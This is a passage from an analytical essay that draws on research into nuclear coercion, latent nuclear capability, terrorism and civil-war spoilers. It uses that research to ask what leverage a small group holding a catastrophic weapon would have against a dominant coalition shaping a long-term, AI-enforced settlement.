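Two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the other six. This is very weak evidence, because if the three successes were scattered at random among the ten threats, at least two would fall among the surprises a third of the time. Surprise was not enough at Suez, where the Soviet Union lacked the means to carry out its threat. The British and French called off their attack because of American economic pressure.

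The political scientist Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the roundtable, comes close to Downes and Glaser's position. He agrees that nuclear coercion usually fails, but compares it to a fire axe behind glass, which is useful in a few desperate situations. When the stakes are high enough, a state may not care how the rest of the world would react.

A threat can surprise a coalition that drafts its settlement without knowing that an excluded group has a catastrophic weapon. But the Japanese believed the second threat because they had seen Hiroshima, and a group with only one weapon would use it up by demonstrating it. Such surprises would also become rarer as the weapons became common. A coalition that expected small groups to have them would offer a group nothing only if it thought it could safely refuse the group despite its weapons.

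A coalition might also make concessions before anyone threatened it. Downes and Glaser consider whether states have done this, since such cases would not appear in a list of threats. They know of no examples, and think a target has good reason to wait, because the challenger may never make the threat and the target can still give in if it does. This is a serious objection to granting excluded groups a share in advance, but it assumes that a group will make a demand before it attacks and that the coalition will still be able to meet it. A constitution that AI systems enforce for millions of years might prevent the coalition from meeting such a demand.

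### Which baseline?

The same threat can look like deterrence to one side and compellence to the other. In the 1950s, the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan. Americans saw this as deterrence, but Sechser cites critics who pointed out that from Beijing it looked like an attempt to make China accept the division of its country. Beardsley raises a similar problem about the Cuban missile crisis. If the starting point is the situation before the Soviet missiles arrived in Cuba, the Soviet Union was the challenger, and it won the removal of American missiles from Turkey.

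Sechser solves this by taking the material situation at the time of the threat as the baseline, regardless of who has the better claim. In 1950, China warned the United States not to cross into North Korea. Washington had already approved the crossing, but its troops had not crossed, so Sechser treats the warning as deterrence. He also treats it as deterrence when a state seizes an island and warns the previous owner to drop its claim, because the previous owner can comply by doing nothing.

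By this rule, a threat to attack over a draft settlement is deterrence, even if every member of the coalition has approved the draft. It becomes compellence only when the settlement takes effect. The content of the demand also matters. If the group threatens to attack unless it can send its own ships to a galaxy that nobody has reached, the coalition can comply by leaving the ships alone. If the group demands a galaxy that the coalition already holds, or a vote on later decisions, the coalition has to act to comply. An excluded group therefore does better to make its claim before a settlement takes effect, and to ask for the freedom to take something rather than ask the coalition to give it something.

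The baseline determines which historical record is relevant, but it doesn't change what the group would lose by attacking. In the earlier Nash example, the group lost 2 by attacking and another 30 through retaliation. If the coalition is about to kill everyone in the group, its members will lose everything anyway, so the loss of 32 no longer deters them. If the coalition only means to shut them out of the long-term future, they still have their lives and property, and would still lose 32 by attacking. Under Sechser's rule, a threat to attack is deterrent in both cases, but the threat to attack if excluded is about as hard to believe as a demand for a share. It becomes more believable if the group's members care more about the distant future than about their own lives.

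Deterrence may also work less well than people usually assume. Nina Tannenwald, who wrote a history of the taboo on using nuclear weapons, argues in the roundtable that much of Sechser and Fuhrmann's case applies to deterrence too. She thinks nuclear threats fail largely because of norms against using the weapons, which still apply when a state is defending itself. Argentina, for example, seized the Falklands from Britain even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

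Incentives make a better case for deterrence than success rates do, because someone defending their own survival has more reason to carry out a threat. Success rates can't settle the question because successful deterrence often leaves no crisis to count. Fearon (2002) shows that the crises that do occur are misleading as well. A challenger that cares little about an issue doesn't provoke a defender that looks committed, so the challengers that do are unusually determined. Among observed cases, the most credible deterrent threats should therefore be the most likely to fail.

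Deterrence may also take very little destructive power. Boyd, in *The Intangible Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, argues that the social and political effects of a limited nuclear attack could greatly exceed the physical damage, just as the response to the September 11 attacks cost far more than the attacks did. He discusses an estimate that one bomb over Manchester would kill 81,000 people and injure 212,000, and says it largely leaves out what people would do afterwards, such as fleeing the region or selling their shares. If he is right, *D* is very large even for a single bomb. A coalition that would gain little by eliminating a few hundred people might then decide that even a small chance of one explosion was too much. Boyd also stresses that many of these effects depend on human decisions, so a well-prepared government could reduce them. An unprovoked attack would also bring demands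 for revenge, which would make the attack worse for the group too.

### What a cheap, deniable weapon changes

A cheap weapon of mass destruction would rarely help a group seize a share of resources, because neither a pathogen nor a nuclear warhead can occupy territory. A cyberattack might be an exception if it could take lasting control of the machines that hold the resources, but that would be conquest, and the group would not need to bargain.

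A destructive weapon might protect a group while it seized something by other means. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear state can coerce another if it has an effective way to win a limited conventional fight and enough surviving nuclear weapons to make escalation unattractive. A few hundred people with no army could not apply the conventional pressure this requires. Even states have gained little this way. Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 23 military confrontations over territory between 1945 and 1995 and found that force brought no major gains in 70 per cent of them.

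The group has a better chance of meeting the other condition, that carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Most of the harm that makes nuclear threats hard to believe would come from how other people respond, and they can punish only an attacker they can identify, so an untraceable attack would avoid most of it. A group that is certain to lose would still need a reason to attack. It might do so out of anger, or in the hope that a first attack would make its next threat more believable.

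Anonymous threats are also better suited to preventing an action than to obtaining something. A coalition can obey a demand not to kill people who hold certain values without learning who made the threat, but it can't hand over a galaxy without knowing who is to receive it.

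## How states have used the ability to build nuclear weapons

States have also tried to benefit from nuclear weapons they haven't built. In 1977, General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia announced that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book *Influence without Arms*, with this threat.

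Yugoslavia was relying on a latent capability, the ability to build a weapon that a state does not yet have. A government carries out this kind of threat by building the weapon, which does it much less harm than using one would. Building is still expensive. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996, and a newcomer may also face sanctions. The threatened harm is also smaller because building a bomb doesn't kill anyone, though rivals can no longer safely invade the new nuclear state and have to live with the risk of accidents and false alarms. Both *k* and *D* in the bargaining model are therefore lower than they are for a threat to use a weapon.

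### Volpe's trade-off

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies governments that have demanded something from the United States in return for staying non-nuclear. Japan, for example, threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme free of restrictions to get Okinawa back. In 2015, Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's uranium enrichment while seeking a defence treaty.

A government that uses its ability to build nuclear weapons to bargain with the United States has to convince the Americans that it will build a bomb if they refuse its demands and that it won't if they agree. As its technology improves, the threat becomes more believable but the promise becomes less so. Volpe therefore expects a government to have the most leverage at an intermediate level of nuclear technology.

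Suppose, for illustration, that one more nuclear state would cost the United States 100 units. The most the United States should pay to prevent this is 100 units multiplied by the reduction in the probability of a bomb that the payment would bring.

| State's capability | Chance it arms if refused | Chance it arms if paid | Most the United States would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 5% | 1% | 4 |
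| Can produce bomb material | 60% | 15% | 45 |
| Has almost finished a bomb | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The same correction applies to the excluded group. In the earlier examples, the coalition would concede up to *D* to a group with no chance of winning, because the concession removed the danger completely. If a concession only reduces the chance of an attack from *q* to *q*′, the coalition should concede at most (*q* − *q*′)*D*.

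A state that is close to having a bomb can still reassure the Americans that it won't build one, but it has to give up more to do so, for instance by dismantling plants or letting inspectors go wherever they like. Eventually the concessions it gets in return are worth less than what it gives up.

Volpe finds the middle range in much the same place in South Korea, Japan and North Korea, around the ability to produce fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs). But he draws on only a handful of governments, and the range is wide enough to include both a country with its first working enrichment plant and one with enough fissile material for several bombs. In his later book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), which adds West Germany and Iran, he says that some states won concessions this way and many others failed.

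### North Korea and Iran

In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless the United States helped it with energy. It had a reactor at Yongbyon and a plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel. The CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs, and American officials considered attacking the country in 1994.

The United States and North Korea made a deal instead. North Korea froze the reactor and the plant and let inspectors watch them. In return, the United States promised heavy fuel oil every year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. This was a large concession to a poor and isolated country, and Volpe's theory would predict it. North Korea could make plutonium but hadn't tested a bomb, and it had facilities it could visibly shut down.

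North Korea received oil, but nobody finished the new reactors. In 2002, an American delegation confronted the North Koreans with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which needs neither a reactor nor plutonium. The deal collapsed. North Korean officials later handed a glass jar of plutonium to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and told his group that they had seen the country's deterrent. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The deal had given the United States about eight years without new plutonium from Yongbyon, a useful but temporary gain.

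Iran began from a worse position because the world learned in 2002 that it had a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Volpe, such discoveries forced Iran to open talks to avert an attack, and it then tried to use the programme as a bargaining chip. But a state caught hiding plants has trouble persuading anyone that it has no others. In 2009, the United States revealed another secret plant near Qom, which it had known about for three years.

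Iran won a concession in the 2015 nuclear agreement, thirteen years after the exposure of Natanz. It accepted close surveillance and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and it kept some of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2018, the United States withdrew from the agreement, and Iran moved closer to a bomb than before. Volpe's trade-off concerns a state's promise not to build weapons, but Iran also had no way to make the United States continue the sanctions relief.

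### Fuhrmann's evidence

Volpe mostly studies compellence, while Fuhrmann mostly studies deterrence and is more optimistic than Volpe about states that are very close to a bomb. Fuhrmann describes three kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to acquire nuclear weapons, as Yugoslavia did. In deterrence by delayed attack, it threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. In deterrence by doubt, it leaves its enemies unsure whether it already has one.

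All of these uses can fail because the weapon doesn't exist yet. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to build a bomb by April 1991. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have one. His forces attacked on the ground in February anyway and won within days, before Iraq could finish a bomb.

Fuhrmann thinks a state can reduce this problem if it can make fissile material, the hardest step in building a bomb, and has a great deal at stake. He thinks it also helps to persuade others that the state will not build a bomb unless it is attacked or threatened, for instance by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work on explosives that has no civilian use. This is his main disagreement with Volpe, who accepts that such steps can reassure people but thinks they require too much sacrifice once a state has produced fissile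 material.

In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on the book, Fuhrmann (2024) explains that he and his collaborators identified latent states by looking for every plant that had enriched uranium or extracted plutonium, from laboratories to commercial factories. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries, though he concedes that the list may miss recent secret plants. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Industrial strength alone doesn't make a state latent. In the early 1980s, Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as fast as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme and worried other governments.

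One of his tests measures how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. It compares the change after one state in a pair became latent with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between pairs and trends that affect all pairs. It works only if the two sets of pairs would otherwise have changed in the same way.

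When the latent state showed restraint, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar over at least the next six years, but they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar when it was racing to build a bomb. Fuhrmann also examines fatal disputes, crises and American troop deployments in *Reaping Rewards* (2024), the statistical chapter of the book. Restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states allied with the United States eventually got more American troops.

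A government usually risks little by casting a vote at the United Nations, so these results fall far short of showing that latent states can extract territory or money. Restraint is also hard to code, because Fuhrmann's statistics record what the latent state was doing, while his theory depends on what its rivals believed, and officials in the same government often disagree about that. He says he came to regard the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies. He also quotes a less favorable view from Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, who concluded that latency by itself "provides few security benefits".

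Fuhrmann agrees with the sceptics that the ability to build nuclear weapons can be dangerous. States that raced for a bomb deterred conflict less reliably, and risked arms races and preventive attacks, in which an enemy strikes before the weapon is ready. With Sarah Kreps, he counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants. Actual attacks are much rarer, as he notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because its prime minister, Menachem Begin, expected that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have several bombs.

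### The attack on Iran in June 2025

In April 2025, Fuhrmann wrote in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that Iran had the technology to build a bomb, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build one. He thought this belief made an attack more likely and ruled out deterrence by proliferation, since nobody will make a concession to prevent something they consider inevitable. Iran could move and hide centrifuges and uranium, so it might still deter an attack if its enemies doubted that they could destroy everything.

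Israel attacked Iran two months later, and the United States joined by bombing the main enrichment sites. Iran's latent capability had failed to prevent the kind of attack it was supposed to deter.

This fits both theories. On Volpe's account, Iran had come too close to a bomb for its promises to be believable, while on Fuhrmann's, it had the right technology but had not convinced its enemies of its restraint. A state that is very close to a bomb and whose rivals believe it will show restraint would help distinguish the theories. Japan is the closest example. Fuhrmann considers it well placed to deter China and North Korea, but it is also an American ally, so it is hard to say how much its plutonium contributes to deterrence.

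Fuhrmann's theory deserves some credit because he described Iran's weakness before the attack. But it is debatable which states count as restrained. He says there is strong evidence that Iran had a weapons programme before 2003, but that its aims since then are much more debated. If Iran was restrained in 2025, the attack is evidence against his theory, unless the theory also accounts for Iran's enemies believing otherwise.

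Latency may still have been useful to Iran before the attack. Nearly 23 years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the strikes, and fear of provoking a dash for a bomb may have been one reason, though Iran's missiles and regional allies may have mattered just as much. The bombing also didn't eliminate the capability. In the following months, international inspectors couldn't confirm where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was, and Iranian engineers still knew how to enrich more.

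### What a small group could sell

No state has ever traded away its knowledge of how to build a bomb. North Korea froze a reactor, and Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in return for relief from sanctions, but their scientists kept their knowledge. Fuhrmann points out that a government could destroy such expertise only by killing hundreds or thousands of people.

These deals still had value because knowledge is not enough to make a bomb. Eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and only seven succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to get a first demonstration plant working, and fifteen to build a large one. A state that gives up its plants and material needs time to replace them, though experience may shorten that time, and others have a fair chance of noticing.

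A group whose capability consists of knowledge, software or a small laboratory may have no such bottleneck. It could hand over one laboratory and still have another, or delete a program in front of witnesses and keep a copy. In 1991, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried centrifuge components under a rose bush in his garden. Those components were useful only to someone who could build a plant around them, but a small group might be able to hide everything it needed in a similar space.

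Suppose an attack would cost the coalition 40, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the group will attack if it gets nothing. If payment removed the danger, the coalition should pay up to 12. If the group would probably keep a copy, and payment reduced the chance only to 25 per cent, the coalition should pay no more than 2, even though the weapon is just as destructive.

The group also has trouble proving that it has a capability to bargain with. A state can reveal its plants because they are hard to destroy. Iran's plant at Fordow lies about 300 feet under a mountain, and Brazil has spread its sensitive sites over four states. If a few hundred people show the coalition their laboratory, the police will probably seize it. The group could try deterrence by doubt, only hinting that it has a weapon, but meeting its demands would leave the coalition just as unsure whether the weapon exists.

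However, the group may not have to give anything up. Other countries don't ask Japan to give up its knowledge of how to separate plutonium. They trust it partly because it would lose a great deal by building a bomb, and a share of the future could give the group something to lose as well. In the earlier Nash example, the group lost 2 by attacking. If it were receiving a share worth 19 that the coalition could take back, it would lose 21.

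This works only if the coalition can find out who attacked. It also requires a share that the coalition can revoke, and the group might reasonably fear losing it even without attacking, as Iran lost its sanctions relief when the United States withdrew it. If AI systems guaranteed the share forever, the group would no longer have that fear, but it would also lose nothing by attacking. A guarantee that ends after an attack would solve both problems if both sides trust whoever decides whether the group attacked. It would still do little to stop a single member who rejects the deal and has kept a copy of the software.

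### Could monitoring supply the assurance?

One objection is that the coalition doesn't need proof of surrender if it can watch the group closely enough. A few hundred known people are much easier to watch than a country. Inspectors could track any scarce material or equipment that an attack requires, as they track uranium. If the attack needs a lot of computing power, data centre owners could report who uses theirs and for what.

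How well this works depends on whether some necessary step is both scarce and visible. Software on an ordinary computer would escape a check on data centres, and a laboratory using common supplies would be hard to distinguish from any other. Inspectors struggle even with uranium. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who called enrichment and reprocessing plants "quite difficult" to verify and said that a state could turn to making weapons very quickly.

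Monitoring can still succeed if it is intrusive enough. Fuhrmann credits the Gulf War and the very intrusive inspections that followed it with stopping Iraq's nuclear programme. But Iraq accepted those inspections because it had lost a war, and it got nothing in return. A coalition that could watch a small group this closely could usually stop the attack, so it would have less reason to make a deal, even though the monitoring would make a deal easier to verify.

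A deal would make most sense if the coalition needed the group's help to monitor it, for instance because the coalition didn't know who the members were or where they worked. The members could then offer to identify themselves and accept surveillance in exchange for a share. Doing so would give up most of their leverage, so they would need a believable promise that the coalition would not arrest them.

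## What terrorists and insurgents have won by violence

Terrorists and rebels are much more like excluded groups than nuclear states are. They are usually too weak to take what they want, so they try to hurt a stronger opponent until it makes concessions. Hundreds of groups have tried this since the 1960s, and political scientists disagree sharply about how much they gained by it.

### Counting victories

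Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, makes the best-known case that terrorism works. He recorded 187 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and found that nearly all belonged to organized campaigns. Each campaign tried to make a democracy leave territory that the attackers saw as their homeland. The Tamil Tigers, who wanted an independent state in Sri Lanka, carried out the most attacks. Pape counted significant policy changes after six of eleven campaigns. He judged that the attackers' causes gained ground in Lebanon, the West Bank and Gaza, and Sri Lanka, but not in Turkey.

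Pape doesn't think bigger campaigns would win bigger concessions. A terrorist group can punish a state but not conquer it, and modern states put up with a great deal of punishment when something important is at stake. He expects states to give up modest goals, but not their physical security or national wealth.

Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, points out that ten of Pape's eleven campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and six were against Israel alone. He also thinks Pape counts tactical gains as victories. For example, Pape treats Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 per cent over the period.

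Pape's data are also limited to groups that used suicide attacks. Scott Ashworth and three colleagues show in *Design, inference, and the strategic logic of suicide terrorism* (2008) that such data can't support his conclusions about why groups adopt the tactic. This limitation makes his success rate hard to interpret too, because the same groups might have done as well by other means.

Abrahms listed the 42 stated aims of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001, and checked how many the groups had achieved. He scored them generously, counting partial successes, crediting terrorism with every success even if a peace process might have helped, and subtracting nothing for backlash.

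Even so, Abrahms found only three successes, or 7 per cent. Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israel out of southern Lebanon in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers controlled part of Sri Lanka from 1990, though the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009. By comparison, the most authoritative study of economic sanctions that he cites gives them a success rate of 34 per cent.

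Abrahms's list of aims can also be sorted by what each group wanted and whom it mainly attacked. Here "military" targets include diplomatic ones, and limited successes count as failures.

| Aim | Achieved by groups that mainly attacked military targets | Achieved by groups that mainly attacked civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 3 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Ideology, or destroying a state | 0 of 7 | 0 of 18 |
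| Other | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 |

Abrahms concludes that the choice of target matters most, since no group that mainly attacked civilians achieved any of its aims. But only two of the 28 groups succeeded, both among the nine that mainly attacked military targets. If the two successes were distributed at random, both would fall among those nine about one time in ten. The pattern is suggestive, but too few groups succeeded to establish it.

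His sample probably also understates success, because all 28 groups were still active after 2001 and a group that gets what it wants usually stops fighting. The Irgun, for example, attacked the British in Palestine until they left, and could not have appeared on a list that began in 2001. Abrahms replies that long-lived groups have had more time to succeed, which is true, but his sample still omits the groups that won early.

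Jones and Libicki's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008) avoids this problem by including groups that had disappeared. It covers 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 268 had ended, and the other 380 had splintered or were still active.

| How the group ended | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|
| It joined the political process | 43% |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
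| It achieved victory | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

Victory therefore accounts for about 27 groups, or 4 per cent of all 648. The 43 per cent that entered politics are harder to classify, because some won real concessions while others may just have given up fighting. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, groups with narrower goals were more likely to make this transition. Unlike a group that wants to abolish a parliament, one that wants a few seats in it has something to negotiate about.

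### Getting talks and getting a settlement

Most of these groups failed to get what they publicly said they wanted, but violence may still have helped them, since they might have got even less without it. Abrahms anticipates the reply that terrorists fail because they are weak, and says it concedes his point that they seldom change policy. He is right, but a weak group deciding whether to attack needs to know whether attacking would improve its chances.

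Comparing groups that use terrorism with groups that don't can make terrorism look harmful to a group's chances even when it helps. Suppose strong groups never use terrorism and succeed 30 per cent of the time. Weak groups would succeed 4 per cent of the time without terrorism and 8 per cent with it, so they all use it. Terrorism has doubled the weak groups' chances, yet the groups that use it succeed far less often than those that don't.

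Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, deals with part of this problem by comparing only rebels fighting civil wars. She followed 106 African rebel groups month by month between 1989 and 2010, and 45 of them used terrorism at some point. She recorded whether each group held formal talks with its government each month and how many of its demands the government met. She then compared these outcomes with the number of successful terrorist attacks the group had made the month before, allowing for its strength, outside support and other features of the war.

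In Thomas's model, each additional attack raised the odds of talks in the following month by about 16 per cent. An otherwise average group had roughly a 30 per cent chance of talks if it made no attacks, 50 per cent if it made six, and 88 per cent if it made about twenty. Ten attacks nearly doubled the rate of substantial concessions. When Thomas excluded minor or procedural concessions, such as a change of venue, and those on security or supplies, ten attacks still multiplied the rate by about 1.6.

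Groups averaged about one attack every three months, so the figures for ten or twenty attacks depend on a few very active groups. These groups may differ from the rest in ways that a four-step scale of rebel strength misses. Rebels might also attack more when they expect talks, to improve their bargaining position, in which case the attacks would precede the talks without causing them.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) also compared rebels in civil wars, but it looked at how the wars ended and reached a much less favourable conclusion about terrorism. Rebels who used terrorism were less likely than other rebels to win or to reach a negotiated settlement. Their wars also lasted longer, which suggests that terrorism can help an organization survive while making its political aims harder to achieve.

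Thomas and Fortna can both be right, because a group can get many meetings and several concessions without getting a settlement. Thomas mentions that Nigeria's government repeatedly offered to negotiate with the Islamist group Boko Haram, which had killed thousands. More than a decade later, Boko Haram and its offshoots were still fighting.

The two also define terrorism differently. Fortna counts groups that systematically and indiscriminately attack the public, while Thomas counts individual attacks, including assassinations and attacks on officials. Thomas's theory is mainly about selective violence. If rebels kill people who cooperate with the government, others learn that the government can't protect them and may turn to the rebels. If the government retaliates indiscriminately, it drives still more people to the rebels. If a group mainly attacked police and soldiers, Abrahms would put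 it in his more successful category, even though Thomas might count some of its attacks as terrorism.

In Thomas's theory, terrorism works largely by shifting control of people and territory. In the bargaining model, it raises both *p*, the group's chance of winning, and *D*, the damage it does. A few hundred people hiding a weapon would have no villages to win over and would have to rely on the damage alone, so her results probably overstate what they could gain.

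### When violence changes what the target believes

Abrahms explains why attacks on civilians fail by drawing on correspondent inference theory, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, people infer someone's goals from the effects of their actions. If a bombing kills shoppers and frightens a whole country, the country's citizens conclude that the bombers wanted to kill and frighten them. They pay much less attention to any demand that troops withdraw from somewhere else.

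A target sees no point in conceding if it thinks the group really wants to destroy its society. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush told Congress that the terrorists hated American freedoms. Al-Qaida's stated demands included an American withdrawal from the Persian Gulf, but few Americans thought leaving would make them safe.

Violence that makes a group's threat more believable can still backfire if the coalition doubts that a concession would prevent further attacks, which is a failure of assurance. The coalition should concede only as much as the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose an attack would do it 40 units of harm, and it puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent if it refuses the group's demand and 5 per cent if it agrees. Agreeing reduces the expected harm by 10 units, so the coalition should accept a concession that harms it by up to that amount.

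Now suppose the group massacres civilians to prove that it is serious. The coalition puts the chance of another attack at 60 per cent if it refuses. It also decides that the group wants to destroy the coalition, so it puts the chance at 55 per cent even if it agrees. The threat has become twice as believable, but the most the coalition should concede has fallen from 10 to 2.

A weakness of this explanation is that the inference may often be correct. Of the 28 aims held by groups that mainly attacked civilians, 18 were ideological or involved destroying a state, so governments may have refused these groups because of what they openly demanded. The best test of Abrahms's theory is a group that attacks civilians but has limited aims. His list has only three territorial aims pursued this way, those of al-Qaida, the Basque separatists of ETA and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. None was achieved,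 but each would also have required a large concession.

Studies that measure the amount of violence suggest that it can bring gains when it is moderate but loses them when it is extreme. *Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) compares parts of Israel that suffered more and fewer attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, especially among traditionally right-leaning groups. Beyond a certain level, however, further attacks made Israelis less accommodating.

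Attacks led Israelis to vote more for right-wing parties, but those parties were themselves moving to the left, so election results alone would have wrongly suggested that opinion had hardened. Gould and Klor's comparison within one country isolates the effect of attacks better than a comparison of very different groups does. But it measures opinions and votes, and a government may not give up land even when its population becomes more willing to.

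In *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2014), Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman found a similar pattern in civil wars. A negotiated settlement became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, because the killing put pressure on the government. But past a certain point, more killing made a settlement less likely.

This qualifies Abrahms's claim. A target seems able to believe that a group's aims are limited when its violence is limited. If any attack on civilians convinced the target that the group wanted to destroy it, even the first few attacks should reduce the chance of a settlement. A group that wants a concession therefore has to do enough harm to matter, but not so much that the target decides it cannot live alongside the group. Rebels can adjust the number of attacks as they learn how the government reacts. A group whose only weapon is a pathogen that could kill millions cannot limit the harm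 in this way, and using the weapon would be strong evidence that its aims were extreme.

The group might avoid this by threatening an attack without carrying it out. These studies provide little evidence about such threats, because almost all the leverage they measure came from attacks that had already happened.

### The Houthis in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, show how much a weaker party can achieve with cheap weapons. In November 2023, they seized a cargo ship, the *Galaxy Leader*, and began attacking others in the Red Sea. They said they would continue until Israel ended its war in Gaza and let aid in. By early 2025, they had attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles, drones and explosive boats.

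American officials put the cost of some Houthi drones at around $2,000 each, while the naval missiles used against them cost about $2 million or more. In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, said its ships had fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 missiles in the Red Sea. At roughly $2 million per SM-2 and $4 million per SM-6, those missiles cost more than half a billion dollars.

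Comparing the price of a drone with the price of an interceptor exaggerates the Houthis' advantage, because a captain who fires a $2 million missile is protecting a crew and a ship worth far more. The larger cost was to trade. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa, and Egypt's revenue from the Suez Canal fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024. Much of the damage therefore fell on a country that couldn't meet the Houthis' demand for an end to the war in Gaza.

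The United States began a much heavier bombing campaign in March 2025. It cost more than $1 billion, according to press reports, and the Houthis shot down at least seven Reaper drones worth about $30 million each. The Houthi-run health ministry said a single strike on the Yemeni fuel port of Ras Isa killed more than 70 people.

On May 6, 2025, Oman announced a ceasefire under which the United States would stop bombing the Houthis and the Houthis would stop attacking American ships. The Houthis said the ceasefire did not cover Israel. In July, they sank two more merchant ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. Israel kept bombing the Houthis, and in August it killed the prime minister of their government and several other ministers. The Houthis suspended their attacks after Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire in October, but warned that they would resume them if the war resumed.

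The Houthis got the United States to stop bombing them without giving up their weapons or their campaign against Israel. They also gained a good deal of prestige by standing up to a superpower. But the bombing was a response to their attacks, so ending it mostly restored what they had before. They did not get Israel to end the war on their terms, and there is little sign that their attacks on shipping brought about the October ceasefire. They also did not win recognition as Yemen's government, and the United States put them back on its list of foreign terrorist organizations in March 2025.

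The Houthis were able to make a separate peace with the United States partly because they could stop attacking American ships while continuing to attack others. This is the advantage of selective damage in Kohlberg and Neyman's theory. The promise was also easy to check, since everyone would know if a missile hit an American ship, and the Houthis had enough weapons left to resume their attacks if the United States resumed bombing. A group with one uncontrollable weapon could not make such a selective and easily checked promise, or hold other weapons in reserve in case the deal failed.

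The Houthis also governed millions of people and controlled mountainous territory that nobody wanted to invade, advantages that a small hidden faction would lack. Their case is therefore better evidence about cheap weapons held by a small state than about cheap weapons held by a few hundred people with no territory.

### The scale of the harm

None of the groups in these studies could threaten a catastrophe, not even Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, or about one for every 100,000 people in the United States. For a country as a whole, *D* was small by the standards of a major war, even when the grief and political effects were enormous. Governments that refused to negotiate could be fairly sure of surviving the next attack.

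A weapon that could kill a large part of the population would give the government far more reason to make a concession, if it believed that doing so would prevent the attack. It would also give the government far more reason to find and destroy the group, and to accept heavy losses in doing so. The record of ordinary terrorism can't show which effect would be larger. It does show that causing more pain doesn't reliably bring larger concessions, even where a group could carry out hundreds of attacks and see how its opponent reacted to each.

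## What armed groups do when a settlement leaves them out

Peace agreements in civil wars are the closest historical parallel to a settlement that gives some party nothing. A government fighting several rebel groups often makes peace with only some of them, and the others get no ministries, seats or money. The signatories then resemble a dominant coalition, though they are usually much weaker. In the 1990s, when agreements in Angola and Rwanda collapsed and hundreds of thousands of people died, political scientists began studying what the excluded groups do next.

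### Limited, greedy and total aims

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, first published in 1997) defines a spoiler as a party that uses violence to wreck a peace agreement. Spoilers that have signed the agreement tend to cheat quietly, because they want the peace to last as long as it strengthens them. Those outside it more often use open violence, such as murdering moderates or massacring civilians whenever talks make progress.

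Stedman also sorts spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler wants something bounded, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may make great sacrifices to get it. A greedy spoiler demands more when it can do so with little loss or risk, and less when its losses mount. A total spoiler wants exclusive power and will not change its mind.

His advice is for the outsiders who oversee peace agreements, usually the United Nations. For limited spoilers he recommends inducement, which means giving the spoiler what it wants, if the other parties can accept the demand. For greedy spoilers he recommends socialization, which means setting rules of acceptable conduct and rewarding or punishing the spoiler based on how well it follows them, because inducement alone would encourage it to ask for more. Total spoilers require coercion, which means defeating them or making them too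 marginal to do much harm.

A total spoiler can't be satisfied with a share because its reservation value is close to the whole prize, however small its chance of winning. The coalition would concede at most *p* + *D*, so there is no bargaining range unless the damage would be almost as bad as losing everything. Paying the group part of what it wants can also make things worse, since it will use the money, territory or time to fight for the rest. (Such a group wants to rule the world that the others live in, unlike an omnicidal group, which wants to destroy it.)

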